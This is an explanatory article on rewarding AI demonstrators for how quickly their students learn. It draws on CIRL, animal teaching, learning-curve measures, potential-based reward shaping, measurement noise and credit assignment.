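# Teaching agents to teach: rewarding a demonstrator for how fast its observers learn

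## Teaching by demonstration and the reward loop

Teaching by demonstration means passing on a skill by performing it in front of a learner. People teach this way in kitchens and workshops, some other animals do something similar, and engineers use it to train robots and software agents. Engineers usually record an expert doing the job well and let the student learn from the recording. A different approach is to reward the demonstrator, at least in part, for how fast its students learn, which can require a performance quite different from that of an expert who is only trying to do the job well.

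*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of making coffee to argue that doing a task efficiently can be an inefficient way to teach it. Someone who makes coffee every morning goes straight to the machine, uses the jar on the counter and finishes in a couple of minutes. A robot watching this sees how to make coffee when nothing goes wrong, but it doesn't learn where the spare supplies are because nobody needed them. A person who wanted the robot to learn would take longer, explaining the steps and showing it the backup supplies and what to do when the pot has stood on the hot plate too long. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol is for.

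### Rewards, policies and two ways to learn from an expert

Most of the research on this problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward is a single number, positive or negative. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze where the agent loses one point per time step, so the shortest way out scores best. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, the probability of each next state given only the current state and action, and the reward for each action in each state. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each state. Its task return is the total reward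 it earns for doing the task itself, and an expert is an agent whose policy earns a task return at or near the maximum.

A student can use an expert's demonstration in two main ways. In imitation, it copies the expert's policy, learning to do what the expert did in each state. The coffee robot would copy the person's movements, and would have nothing to copy on the morning the jar was empty. In inverse reinforcement learning, the student infers the reward the expert was pursuing and then works out its own way to earn it. This carries over better to new situations, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes the basic difficulty that several different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, seeing the person quickly make one cup is good evidence that they want coffee, but doesn't show whether they would accept tea if the coffee ran out.

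Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning normally assume that the expert acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert" and proved that it is not always the human's best strategy when the robot's later performance also matters. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations "optimized for fast learning".

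### What biologists count as teaching

To distinguish teaching from skilled behaviour that others merely happen to observe, most biologists use the definition in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (Caro and Hauser, 1992). An animal teaches if it changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive observer, if the change leaves it worse off or at least brings it no immediate benefit, and if the observer as a result learns something earlier or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or learns something it would not have learned at all. The teacher need not intend to teach or keep track of the pupil's progress. *The cultural evolution of teaching* explains that many psychologists prefer a stricter definition that requires an intention to teach, but animal researchers still typically use the functional one, according to the 2025 review *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying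 and studying social learning and culture*.

In the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis*, for example, an ant that has found food or a new nest leads a single nestmate there in a tandem run. She pauses along the way while the follower loops about and learns the landmarks. Basari, Sendova-Franks and colleagues (2025), in *Differential response by tandem leaders and followers to landmark-rich and landmark-poor environments*, note that the leader could travel four times faster alone. She could also get her nestmate there more quickly by carrying it, but this would teach it less than a tandem run does. Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Lessons from animal teaching*, observe that the carried ant usually travels upside down and facing backwards, and so almost certainly learns no route.

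When Hoppitt and colleagues reviewed the evidence that the follower learns the route, it was only moderate, because nobody had directly shown that former followers find the place faster on later visits. The evidence for meerkats is stronger. Adults bring young pups dead or disabled scorpions, often with the sting removed, and bring intact ones as the pups grow. Pups that researchers gave extra practice on live, stingless scorpions later outperformed siblings that got dead ones. But the adults judge what pups can handle crudely, largely by the sound of their begging calls. When researchers played the calls of older pups to groups with young ones, the adults brought live prey that the pups could not yet handle.

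A learning-speed reward, which rises when the demonstrator's students improve sooner or need fewer lessons, comes close to this definition. It rewards the effect that Caro and Hauser require in the pupil, and it gives the demonstrator a reason to teach even when teaching puts it at a disadvantage. But it does not ensure that the demonstrator changes its behaviour, which the definition also requires. A demonstrator whose ordinary way of working happens to be easy to follow would collect the reward without doing anything differently, and biologists would not call that teaching. So a researcher who wants to claim that the reward produced teaching needs a comparison, for instance with an agent that had the same training but was rewarded only with the task return.

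### Five steps and one formula

To reward an artificial demonstrator for how fast its observers learn, a designer has to build a five-step loop and make a decision at each step.

1. **The demonstrator acts.** It performs the task, perhaps with detours, pauses or repetitions. The designer has to decide how far the performance may stray from the efficient one.
2. **The student observes.** It may see the demonstrator's actions, or only their effects, or nothing once the demonstrator walks out of view.
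3. **The student updates.** It changes its beliefs or its policy by some learning rule. The demonstrator needs an assumption about that rule, its learner model, and a lesson designed for the wrong rule can mislead. It also matters whether the student takes the performance for ordinary work or for a lesson.
4. **The student takes a test.** It may do so alone or with the demonstrator still there to follow, on the same task or on a new one. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), on language models as tutors, reports that whether a reward for learning gains favours teaching over simply telling the answer depends on how the designer measures learning.
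5. **The demonstrator collects its reward.** The designer has to decide how much the student's learning is worth against the task itself, and which of the demonstrator's many actions should get the credit.

A general formula for what the demonstrator tries to maximise is

U = G − C + w × L

Here G is the demonstrator's task return, and C is any cost of teaching that G does not already include, such as the effort of sending messages or preparing materials. L measures how fast the student learns, and w is the weight the designer gives it. Suppose that showing the robot the cupboard delays the coffee, which lowers task return by one point, but saves the robot two later lessons. If L counts lessons saved and there are no other costs, the detour is worthwhile when w is above one half. The demonstrator acts as an ordinary expert when w is zero, and gives little weight to making the coffee when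 w is very large.

Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology is a close parallel, and Hoppitt and colleagues apply it to teaching. If kinship is what makes teaching worthwhile, teaching should evolve when c < br, where c is the fitness cost to the tutor, b is the benefit to the pupil and r is their degree of relatedness. Here r plays the same role as the weight w. Hoppitt and colleagues add that b should be measured relative to what the pupil would have learned anyway, alone or by watching adults. They think this may be why teaching is rare in chimpanzees, which are very good social learners and feed beside their mothers for years, but present in meerkats, whose pups get little chance to learn from adults that eat a scorpion as soon as they catch it. L should likewise subtract what the students would have learned anyway, so that a demonstrator isn't rewarded for their talent.

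The reward also doesn't need a separate term for learning. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human and the robot receive the same reward, so the robot's later mistakes lower the human's reward too. Teaching therefore increases their total reward whenever the gain from better performance afterwards outweighs the loss from a slower demonstration.

### Experts with no stake in the student

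A student can learn from a teacher even when w is zero. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Heess and colleagues, 2019), the teacher was an agent doing its own task, unaware that a learner was watching. The learner was rewarded only for reaching a goal in one of eight corners of a two-room world, not for following or copying the teacher. The teacher's presence made no difference when the learner could see the goal. When only the teacher had the goal's location, the learner did much better with the teacher than alone, because it had learned to walk up to the teacher and follow it.

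Learning to follow the teacher did not prepare the learner to act alone. When the researchers removed the teacher, the learner did not try to leave its starting room unless it could already see a goal. They then hid the teacher more and more often, in a quarter of cases at first and eventually in all of them, and the learner became able to manage alone. The teacher's behaviour was useful even when the two had no common interest. In one variant with two identical-looking fruits, the fruit that was good for the teacher was bad for the learner. A learner with memory watched where the teacher went and took the other fruit.

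Borsa's teacher had private information. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) studied experts whose only advantage was skill. Their agents had to visit three goals in a hidden order, earning one point for each correct visit and losing 1.5 for each wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learners learned nothing useful from the experts around them. In every training run, they touched only the first goal, which was always safe, and then stopped.

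Ndousse and colleagues trace the failure to the student's learning rule. The policy gradient, a standard method, adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that follows. Suppose a student watches an expert pick up a key and open a door, in a task that gives a reward only at the final goal. If the student doesn't reach the goal in that episode, the rule multiplies every adjustment by zero and the policy doesn't change. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the student to predict what it would see next. When the expert unexpectedly opens a door, the prediction error changes the student's internal representation of the world even without a reward.

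With this addition, students outscored the experts by the end of most training runs. The students waited while an expert incurred the penalties for finding the right order, then followed the expert. Other runs failed completely. Successful students also tended to become dependent on the experts, and lost their ability to do the task alone unless training included plenty of solo practice.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the task into a simulated three-dimensional world. They trained agents that could learn a route from a demonstrator, even a human one, and keep following it after the demonstrator had left. The demonstrators in training were hard-coded bots, so the researchers concentrated on improving the student. They used memory, demonstrators that came and went, an extra training signal for keeping track of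 the demonstrator, and a steadily widening range of tasks. Without the memory or the tracking signal, the agents scored nothing.

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, then tried the prediction remedy in a world modelled on the game Minecraft and found that seeing an expert did not help, even with the remedy. Agents that could not see the expert averaged 15.4 achievements per episode, while agents that could see it averaged 14.4 without the remedy and 15.4 with it. This is weak evidence against social learning, because the expert itself averaged only 15.8, which left little room for improvement. In a separate experiment without experts, agents in a group reached some of the harder achievements more often than solitary agents did, apparently because they could use crafting tables that others had built. A student's score can therefore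 rise in a group without the student having learned anything, which is a reason to test it alone.

These failures are a problem for a learning-speed reward because they lie in the student, while the reward changes what the demonstrator does. If the student's learning rule learns nothing from what it sees, L stays flat whatever the demonstrator tries, and the reward gives the demonstrator no information about what would work better. Hoppitt and colleagues expect learning to come first in evolution too, with a form of teaching appearing only in species whose young can already learn in the corresponding way from adults that are not teaching.

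### Teaching as a cooperative skill

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for machines that help people and each other find joint gains, includes teaching among the communication skills such machines would need. It describes teaching as an advanced form of social learning in which the more capable agents also change their behaviour to help their students learn better. The motive was partly practical, since a program such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, would be much more useful if people could learn directly from its inner workings.

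They singled out the problem of delay. Nobody can judge a teacher until the student has learned, so feedback may come long after the teaching began. In the kitchen, the person opens the cupboard on Monday and the jar runs out the following week. By then the robot has watched many other things, and its success with the spare coffee has to be traced back to a few seconds of one morning. The agenda listed some early attempts to solve this. One uses second-order gradients, which let the teacher calculate how its action will alter the student's next update. In another, which draws on inverse reinforcement learning, the teacher works out in advance which demonstrations would most reduce the student's uncertainty about the reward. A teacher that can predict the student's learning does not have to wait for the test, but the quality of its lessons is limited by the accuracy of its learner model.

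## Measuring how fast a student learns

To reward a demonstrator for how fast its students learn, a designer first has to measure that speed as a number. Suppose the student takes a test before the first lesson and another after each lesson. Let m(0) be the starting score and m(t) the score after lesson t, with every score between 0 and 1. The student's learning curve is the plot of these scores against t. There are at least five common ways to reduce that curve to a single number, and the choice can change which of two students counts as the faster learner, and so which demonstrator counts as the better teacher.

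### Five measures of one curve

The simplest measure is the time to threshold, which is the number of lessons the student needs to reach a chosen score m*:

T* = the smallest t for which m(t) ≥ m*

To use T* as a reward, the designer subtracts one point from the demonstrator's score for every lesson that begins with the student below the threshold m*, and ends the course when the student reaches it. The total is then −T*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the threshold can include a safety condition, so that a robot that makes good coffee but often leaves the hot plate on would not pass.

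Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach*, used the logarithm of this time. Their teacher earned nothing until the student passed the threshold, and then received

−log(T*/T′)

where T′ is the largest number of steps allowed. With this reward, halving the time is always worth the same amount (log 2, or about 0.69), whether the student goes from 40 lessons to 20 or from 4 to 2. It also makes gambles more attractive. If a demonstration gets half the students through in two lessons and the other half in eight, the average is five lessons, but the expected reward is the same as for a demonstration that takes everyone exactly four.

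Learning progress is the change in the score from one lesson to the next:

m(t) − m(t − 1)

It gives the demonstrator something after every lesson, and it is negative if the student got worse. One drawback is that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95, which is usually harder to achieve. Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, suggest using the logarithm of the remaining error instead. With −log(1 − m) in place of m, every halving of the student's errors counts the same. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, and without it the teacher would lose reward when the student improved.)

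The area under the learning curve adds up the scores along the way. If the tests come at times t(1), t(2) and so on, the textbook formula is

area = sum over k of ½ [m(k) + m(k + 1)] × [t(k + 1) − t(k)]

where m(k) is here the score on the k-th test. When the lessons are evenly spaced, the mean score after each lesson does nearly the same job. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, use that version for language models that revise their answers after a teacher's comments.

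Final gain ignores the path entirely. It is m(T) − m(0), where T is the last lesson.

All of these measures depend on what counts as a step. If t counts lessons, a demonstrator can seem to teach faster by making each lesson longer. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) dealt with this by dividing learning progress by the time the student needed to process the example.

### Two students who change places

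Suppose two student robots, A and B, are learning to make coffee. Each robot's score is the share of test mornings on which it makes coffee without help, and both start at 0. Over five lessons, A scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.78, while B scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95.

| Measure | Student A | Student B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons to reach 0.7 | 3 | 4 | A |
| −log(T*/T′), with threshold 0.7 and T′ = 5 | 0.51 | 0.22 | A |
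| Mean score over five lessons | 0.606 | 0.53 | A |
| Lessons to reach 0.9 | not reached | 5 | B |
| Final gain | 0.78 | 0.95 | B |

A demonstrator that repeats the everyday routine might produce A's curve. One that spends the early lessons on the spare supplies and the overheated pot might produce B's, because those lessons help little until the robot can combine them with the rest.

A demonstrator rewarded for time to 0.7 would learn to teach the routine and leave out the cupboard. It would also have no reason to keep teaching once the robot reached 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the rare cases worth teaching, but the demonstrator then gets the same low reward for a student stuck at 0.8 as for one stuck at 0.1. Until it gets a student to 0.9, it can't tell which of its attempts were better.

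The mean score doesn't have this problem, but it favours teaching that produces early gains. If the student keeps it, a gain of 0.1 in the first lesson raises all five scores, while the same gain in the last lesson raises only one. The strength of this effect depends on how many lessons the designer counts. If both robots stayed at their final scores, B's mean would overtake A's at lesson eight. Final gain rewards any order and pace of teaching equally, as long as the student reaches the same score by the last lesson.

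### Why speed enters through discounting

Learning progress looks like a reward for speed, since the demonstrator collects it lesson by lesson. But if the designer simply adds it up, the speed disappears:

[m(1) − m(0)] + [m(2) − m(1)] + … + [m(T) − m(T − 1)] = m(T) − m(0)

The intermediate scores cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. The demonstrator therefore gets the same reward for a student that learns nothing until the last lesson and then jumps to 0.95 as for one that reached 0.95 in the first lesson.

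Speed comes in when later rewards count for less. Let each step of delay multiply a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and let the student's life go on indefinitely. The discounted sum of learning progress is then

P = [m(1) − m(0)] + γ [m(2) − m(1)] + γ² [m(3) − m(2)] + …

Now m(1) appears with a weight of 1 and again with a weight of −γ, m(2) appears with γ and −γ², and so on. Collecting the terms gives

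P = (1 − γ) [m(1) + γ m(2) + γ² m(3) + …] − m(0)

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to one. Discounted learning progress is therefore a weighted average of all the student's later scores, with the earliest weighted most, minus its starting score, which makes it a kind of area under the student's learning curve.

The discount factor therefore sets how much speed matters. If both robots stay at their final scores indefinitely, A's demonstrator gets the higher reward when γ is 0.8 (0.622 against 0.603), and B's does when γ is 0.9 (0.759 against 0.697). The two rewards are equal when γ is about 0.83.

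In a course that stops after T lessons, the last score has a weight of γ to the power T − 1, which can be most of the total weight. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, the last of five scores has a weight of 0.96, so the demonstrator is in effect rewarded for final gain. Over 200 lessons, the last score's weight falls to about 0.14. A designer who wants to reward speed in a short course needs a much lower γ than is usual for long tasks.

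An alternative is to reward the teacher for the student's final gain but keep the training very short. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a language model write practice problems for another. The student copy trained on them for only ten steps, and the teacher's reward was the rise in the student's accuracy on a separate set of hard problems. When the teacher's recent rewards averaged more than one percentage point, the improved student became the new baseline, and the teacher was then rewarded only for progress beyond it.

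### Does adding learning progress change the best way to teach?

Lewandowski and colleagues used learning progress as an addition to time to threshold. Until the student passed, their teacher received at each step

−1 + m(t + 1) − m(t)

The −1 at each step before the threshold is the real objective, and the learning-progress reward helps the teacher find out how to meet it. With the −1 alone, the teacher gets the same reward at every step until the student reaches the threshold. Adding learning progress lets the teacher see at once whether its last action made the student better or worse. They state that this addition does not change the optimal teaching policy.

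The claim rests on a theorem about *potential-based reward shaping* that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Give every state s of the world a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add to its reward

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent's best policies stay the same, whatever potential the designer picks. The reason is the same cancellation as before. As *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) sets out, over H steps the added rewards come to

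γᴴ Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The remaining term is a constant, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the same for every policy from a given starting state. In teaching, the state is the student and the potential is the student's test score.

However, the formula that Lewandowski and colleagues used has no γ in it. This makes no difference if the teacher does not discount. If it does, their learning progress splits into two parts:

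m(t + 1) − m(t) = [γ m(t + 1) − m(t)] + (1 − γ) m(t + 1)

The part in brackets is proper shaping. The remainder is an extra reward for the student's current score at every step, which again rewards the area under the curve. The teachers in the step-size experiments described below used a γ of 0.99, so the extra is at most 0.01 per step, but over a long course this can be enough to change the ranking. Suppose one teaching method leaves the student at 0 for 99 steps and lifts it to the threshold of 0.95 on the hundredth. A second method lifts it to 0.94 at once but needs 101 steps to reach 0.95. The first method is better on time to threshold, but with learning progress added in this form, the second earns about 0.23 more reward. Most people would probably prefer the second method too, but that preference reflects a different objective from minimising time to threshold.

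When teaching stops after H steps, the term γᴴ Φ(final state) remains, and it depends on how the teacher taught. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts at each step the potential it added at the previous one, so the potential added at the last step is never subtracted. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. For a teacher, this means subtracting the student's whole score from the reward when the course ends. Lewandowski and colleagues' reward does not include this subtraction.

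For students that pass, this hardly matters. Without discounting, overshooting the threshold adds at most 1 − m* to the teacher's total, which is less than the one point lost for an extra step. (If the student's learning is partly random, a larger expected overshoot could still outweigh a small expected saving of time.) It matters more for students that run out of time, because the teacher's total then includes the final score, and leaving a student at 0.6 is better than leaving it at 0.1. Plain time to threshold treats those two failures alike, and so does correct shaping. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only reward is at the goal and the final potential is zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return. So some of the help that rewarding learning progress gives an inexperienced teacher may come from breaking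 the theorem's conditions.

When a demonstrator has a task of its own, a learning-speed reward is supposed to change its best policy, and a reward that meets those conditions exactly can't do that. If a designer added perfectly shaped learning progress to the reward for making coffee, the efficient expert's performance would still be the best one, and the demonstrator would have no reason to open the cupboard. Shaping is useful only when another part of the reward, such as time to threshold, already makes teaching worthwhile.

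Lewandowski and colleagues also describe additions to the reward that, as they acknowledge, change the objective. Adding only the new score gives −1 + m(t + 1) per step, so the teacher's penalty equals the student's remaining error. They note that the best policy then resembles one that maximises the area under the curve. When the scale of the scores changes, as it does in Atari video games, they suggest a reward of plus one for any rise and minus one otherwise. The weakness of this rule is that a student whose score drops sharply once and recovers in four small steps earns its teacher three points despite having learned nothing overall.

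### Early experiments with rewards for speed

In the two papers these formulas come from, the teachers choose what a student practises on or how it updates, rather than demonstrating. The reward for fast learning is the same.

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the student was a neural network learning to classify images or text, and the teacher was a much smaller network. Training examples arrived in random batches, and the teacher decided whether the student should learn from each example or skip it. It based the decision on the example's label, how far training had progressed, and how well the student was doing on that example. The researchers split the training data in half. The teacher learned its policy on one half and then, with the policy fixed, taught a new student on the other.

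On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the taught student reached 96% accuracy with roughly 45% of the training data that an untaught student used. The proportion was about 50% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 75% for IMDB film reviews. Skipping the same proportion of examples at random worked less well, and so did a fixed rule that started with easy examples and gradually added harder ones.

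The teachers learned different methods for different students. With images, they skipped more and more of the easy examples as training went on. With film reviews, the teacher started with the easy ones. The reward was the same in both cases, and nobody had told the teachers to use either method.

These savings count only the examples the student trained on. The student also had to make a prediction on every example the teacher rejected, because the teacher used the result. Fan and colleagues also measured training time on CIFAR-10, and the taught student was still faster. Its teacher had already finished its own training on MNIST, with a simple network and handwritten digits, and was now teaching a 32-layer network to classify photographs. Transfer also worked in the opposite direction, and from a 32-layer student to a 110-layer one.

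They trained a separate teacher for final accuracy, using the student's score after 15 passes through the data as the reward. On the film reviews, its student reached 89.46%, compared with 88.54% for an untaught student and 88.80% for the easy-first rule. This gain of less than one point is modest beside the savings in data, but the untaught student was already near its maximum accuracy, so the teacher had little room to improve it.

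Lewandowski and colleagues compared the rewards directly. In Four Rooms, a small grid world, the teacher chose where the student started each practice run. In Fetch Reach, a simulated robot arm, it chose how widely to spread the practice goals. In both, the student's aim was to do well on a harder target task. The table gives the area under the student's learning curve on that task, averaged over ten runs.

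| Teacher's reward | Four Rooms | Fetch Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Time to threshold plus learning progress | 26.54 | 34.55 |
| Time to threshold alone | 20.25 | 16.52 |
| Reward from *Learning to Teach* | 23.6 | 14.18 |

Learning progress was significantly better in every comparison except the one with 23.6. Measuring results by the area under the curve may have favored it a little, since that area includes progress made before the threshold and the other two rewards don't. But this probably doesn't fully explain a doubling in Fetch Reach.

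The teacher's observations mattered at least as much as its reward. The successful teachers saw a summary of how the student behaved. When the researchers gave the teacher the student's raw parameters instead and kept the same reward, the area in Four Rooms fell from 26.54 to 2.12.

In further experiments, the teacher could double the student's step size (how far each update moves its parameters), halve it or leave it alone. When the student had only 200 steps to reach the threshold, adding learning progress was critical for finding a good policy quickly. The researchers then trained a teacher on artificial data and tried it on real images. It beat the best constant step size on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but the constant step size did better on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the artificial data had not prepared the teacher for the difficulties of CIFAR-10.

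### Noise and the cost of testing

All these formulas treat the test score as exact, but a student that knows 70% of the material and answers 100 questions will score 70 give or take about 4.6. Learning progress is the difference between two such scores, so its error is about 6.5 points if the tests are independent. Student A's progress in its last two lessons was 5 points and 3 points, so a demonstrator rewarded for it would mostly be learning from chance variation. Each test would need about 4,200 questions to reduce the error in the difference to one point.

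Noise can make a student appear to reach a threshold too early, because one lucky score is enough. A student whose true level is 0.65 will score at least 0.7 on a 100-question test about one time in six. If it takes five such tests, the chance that it passes at least one is about 60%. More frequent testing therefore makes students look faster. Requiring two passes in a row would help, but it would also add a delay. Noise affects the mean score less, since the errors of five tests partly cancel.

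A student's performance fluctuates during training, so a longer test doesn't remove all the noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter language model at 30 points near the end of its training. Its accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. Averaging over several of these points made comparisons between models more reliable, as did replacing right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure of the probability the model assigned to the correct text. Others have since built this kind of measure into rewards for teachers.

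They also found that the ratio of the spread in the models' scores to the noise predicted whether a test would rank small models in the same order as large ones, so low noise is not enough by itself. By the same reasoning, a test for a demonstrator has to separate good teaching from bad. A test that every student passes whatever the demonstrator does is useless, even if it is very precise.

Measuring time to threshold also takes a lot of computation, because each measurement requires training a student from the beginning until it reaches the threshold. In a simple maze, Lewandowski and colleagues ran 300 courses to train one teacher, each with a new student that could make up to 1,000 practice runs, or up to 300,000 runs in all. Fan and colleagues needed about 50 courses on MNIST. Sundaram and colleagues kept each course to ten training steps, but had to train several students in parallel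 on the same problems and average the results, because a single student's results were too noisy. They name the amount of computation as their method's main limitation.

For this reason, many researchers reward a substitute for learning. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* notes that measuring how one training example affects the final objective usually takes too much computation, if it is possible at all, and instead uses signals such as the drop in the student's error on the current material. But substitutes can fail. When Sundaram and colleagues rewarded a teacher for setting moderately difficult problems, one of three training runs produced a teacher whose students made little or no progress. Teachers rewarded for measured progress gave much more consistent results.

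### What would the student have learned anyway?

Final gain measures how much a student improves on its earlier performance, but students can improve without any teaching. Cupiał and colleagues let language models try the same problem up to ten times. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose by 20.7 percentage points when the models just tried again, and by 36.9 points when each had the best available teacher commenting on its mistakes. More than half of the gain seen with a teacher therefore also occurred without one. The gains also varied much more between students than between teachers.

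The designer can subtract what the student would have learned anyway by testing a similar student that had no teacher. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, do this for a language model that tutors another in mathematics. They test the student repeatedly with and without the tutoring conversation, and reward the tutor with the difference in accuracy. But they note in a footnote that the untutored score doesn't depend on the tutor, because the student's parameters never change. Maximising the gain is therefore the same as maximising the final score.

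More generally, subtracting something that the demonstrator can't influence doesn't change the best way to teach a given student. It does reduce noise, because the demonstrator's reward no longer jumps when it happens to get a talented student. If the demonstrator can choose whom to teach, rewarding it for gain rather than final score would lead it to pick the students with the most to learn from it instead of those that were already strongest.

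### Rewarding the average student or the slowest

Several observers often watch the same demonstration. Suppose one demonstration gets four students to the threshold in 2, 2, 2 and 10 lessons, and another gets each of them there in 5. The first is better on average (4 lessons against 5), but its slowest student takes twice as long as any student in the second.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, treat this as a choice between two objectives. Let D be the set of lessons that everyone receives, and R(s, D) the teaching risk, a measure of how far student s ends up from the target. The teacher can choose D to minimise the average,

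sum over s of p(s) × R(s, D)

where p(s) is the probability of meeting a student of type s, or it can minimise the worst case,

the largest R(s, D) over all s

Rewarding the demonstrator for the lowest result in the class keeps it from neglecting some students to raise the average, but this reward is hard to learn from. Only one student's result counts at a time, and when tests are noisy, that student will often be the unluckiest rather than the slowest. If one student can't learn from any demonstration, the reward doesn't change however much the demonstrator helps the others. In a large class, rewarding the average result of the slowest quarter would be a reasonable compromise.

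*Iterative Classroom Teaching* (2018) studied a teacher that shows one sequence of examples to many learners, who differ in how fast they learn and what they already know. For one standard type of learner, teaching N students individually takes a number of examples proportional to N, while a shared sequence takes a number proportional to the smaller of N and d, where d is the number of quantities the students have to learn. Sharing therefore saves many examples when N is much larger than d. Dividing the class into groups with similar ability or prior knowledge gave a good balance between each student's work and the effort of running separate lessons.

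Averaging also changes the shape of the learning curve. If one student jumps from 0 to 1 at lesson two and another at lesson eight, their average stays at one half for six lessons, though neither student ever scored one half. Averages can also mislead when students drop out. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* followed pupils in Chinese classrooms and found that the average share of correct answers rose from 0.656 on the first practice of a pitch to 0.727 on the thirtieth. But fewer and fewer pupils were still practising by then, and those who continued may have been better to begin with. The study therefore recomputed the curve using only the cases that reached thirty repetitions, which were 11.8% of the total. A demonstrator's reward needs the same correction, because otherwise it will rise whenever a weak student drops out.

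Even a designer who cares only about the average has good reason to train with students that differ. *The Assistance Dilemma* acknowledges that a tutor trained against a single frozen student may fit that student's failings. Xu and colleagues tested this with seven types of simulated student, six of which accepted help only in a particular form, such as a worked step or a comparison of alternatives. A tutor trained only with the seventh, undemanding type brought the students to 52.0% accuracy on average, only slightly above the 48.6% with an untrained tutor. Training with four of the types raised the average to 69.0%, and the improvement extended to the three types not used in training.

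## Training a demonstrator when the reward comes late

Even with a good measure of the student's learning, a demonstrator has to work out which of its actions produced the improvement. The test may come long after the lesson, and the demonstrator then has to divide a single score among all the actions it took before the test. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

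The way most artificial students learn makes it harder to tell which advice helped. *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2019) explains that a neural-network student usually stores its experiences and updates on a random sample of them. One update can combine recent advice with older advice, so an improvement that follows a piece of advice may be due to an earlier one.

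Ordinary reinforcement learning also maximises reward only within one episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, point out that an attempt to change another agent's behaviour usually takes effect only after many updates, spread over several episodes. A demonstrator trained in the ordinary way would lose reward by making its detour to the cupboard, and its training would not count the later benefit.

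### Treating a student's whole training as one episode

The simplest remedy is to make the demonstrator's episode long enough to include the student's learning. Kim and colleagues call this episode a session. A session begins with an untrained student and ends when the student's performance levels off. A new untrained student then takes its place. The designer doesn't need to know how the student learns, because every delayed effect falls inside the session.

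The drawback is the length. If one run of the task takes T steps and the student needs 500 runs, the demonstrator has to learn how to act over 500 × T steps, and it gets only one complete result per trained student. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had this problem when they trained teachers to suggest moves in the video game Pac-Man. With Zimmer's earlier method, the teacher had to observe all 1,000 of a student's games to complete one session, so training it for 500 sessions took half a million games. Sessions with their own method, described below, took between 18 and 42 games on average.

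Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, worked out how to assign credit correctly within such a session when the student learns from batches. Suppose the student plays 100 games in parallel and then updates once on all of them. The demonstrator's action in game 7 affects that update, which affects all of the next 100 games. Their method therefore credits the action with the average later return across the whole batch, whereas a standard method would count only what followed in game 7. It also adds up the learning signals from the 100 games instead of averaging them, because each game has only about a hundredth of the influence on the student's update, and averaging would make the signal vanish as batches grew.

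The resulting gradient is provably correct on average. An earlier method, M-FOS, gave too much weight to returns in the current episode. That error would lead a demonstrator to undervalue teaching.

### Putting a value on each piece of advice

Much of the early work avoided the wait by rewarding the teacher immediately with an estimate of how useful its advice was. In these experiments, the teacher suggested an action, and the student carried it out and learned from the result as usual. Giving advice differs from demonstrating, but it poses the same credit assignment problem.

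Fachantidis and colleagues gave their Pac-Man teacher a limited number of suggestions and rewarded each one with

r = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, â)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the teacher expects after action a in situation s, a* is the action it suggests, and â is the action the student was about to take. If the suggested action is worth 300 points and the student's is worth 120, the teacher earns 180. It earns nothing for staying silent. In a second version, â is the worst available action, so the teacher doesn't need to know what the student was about to do.

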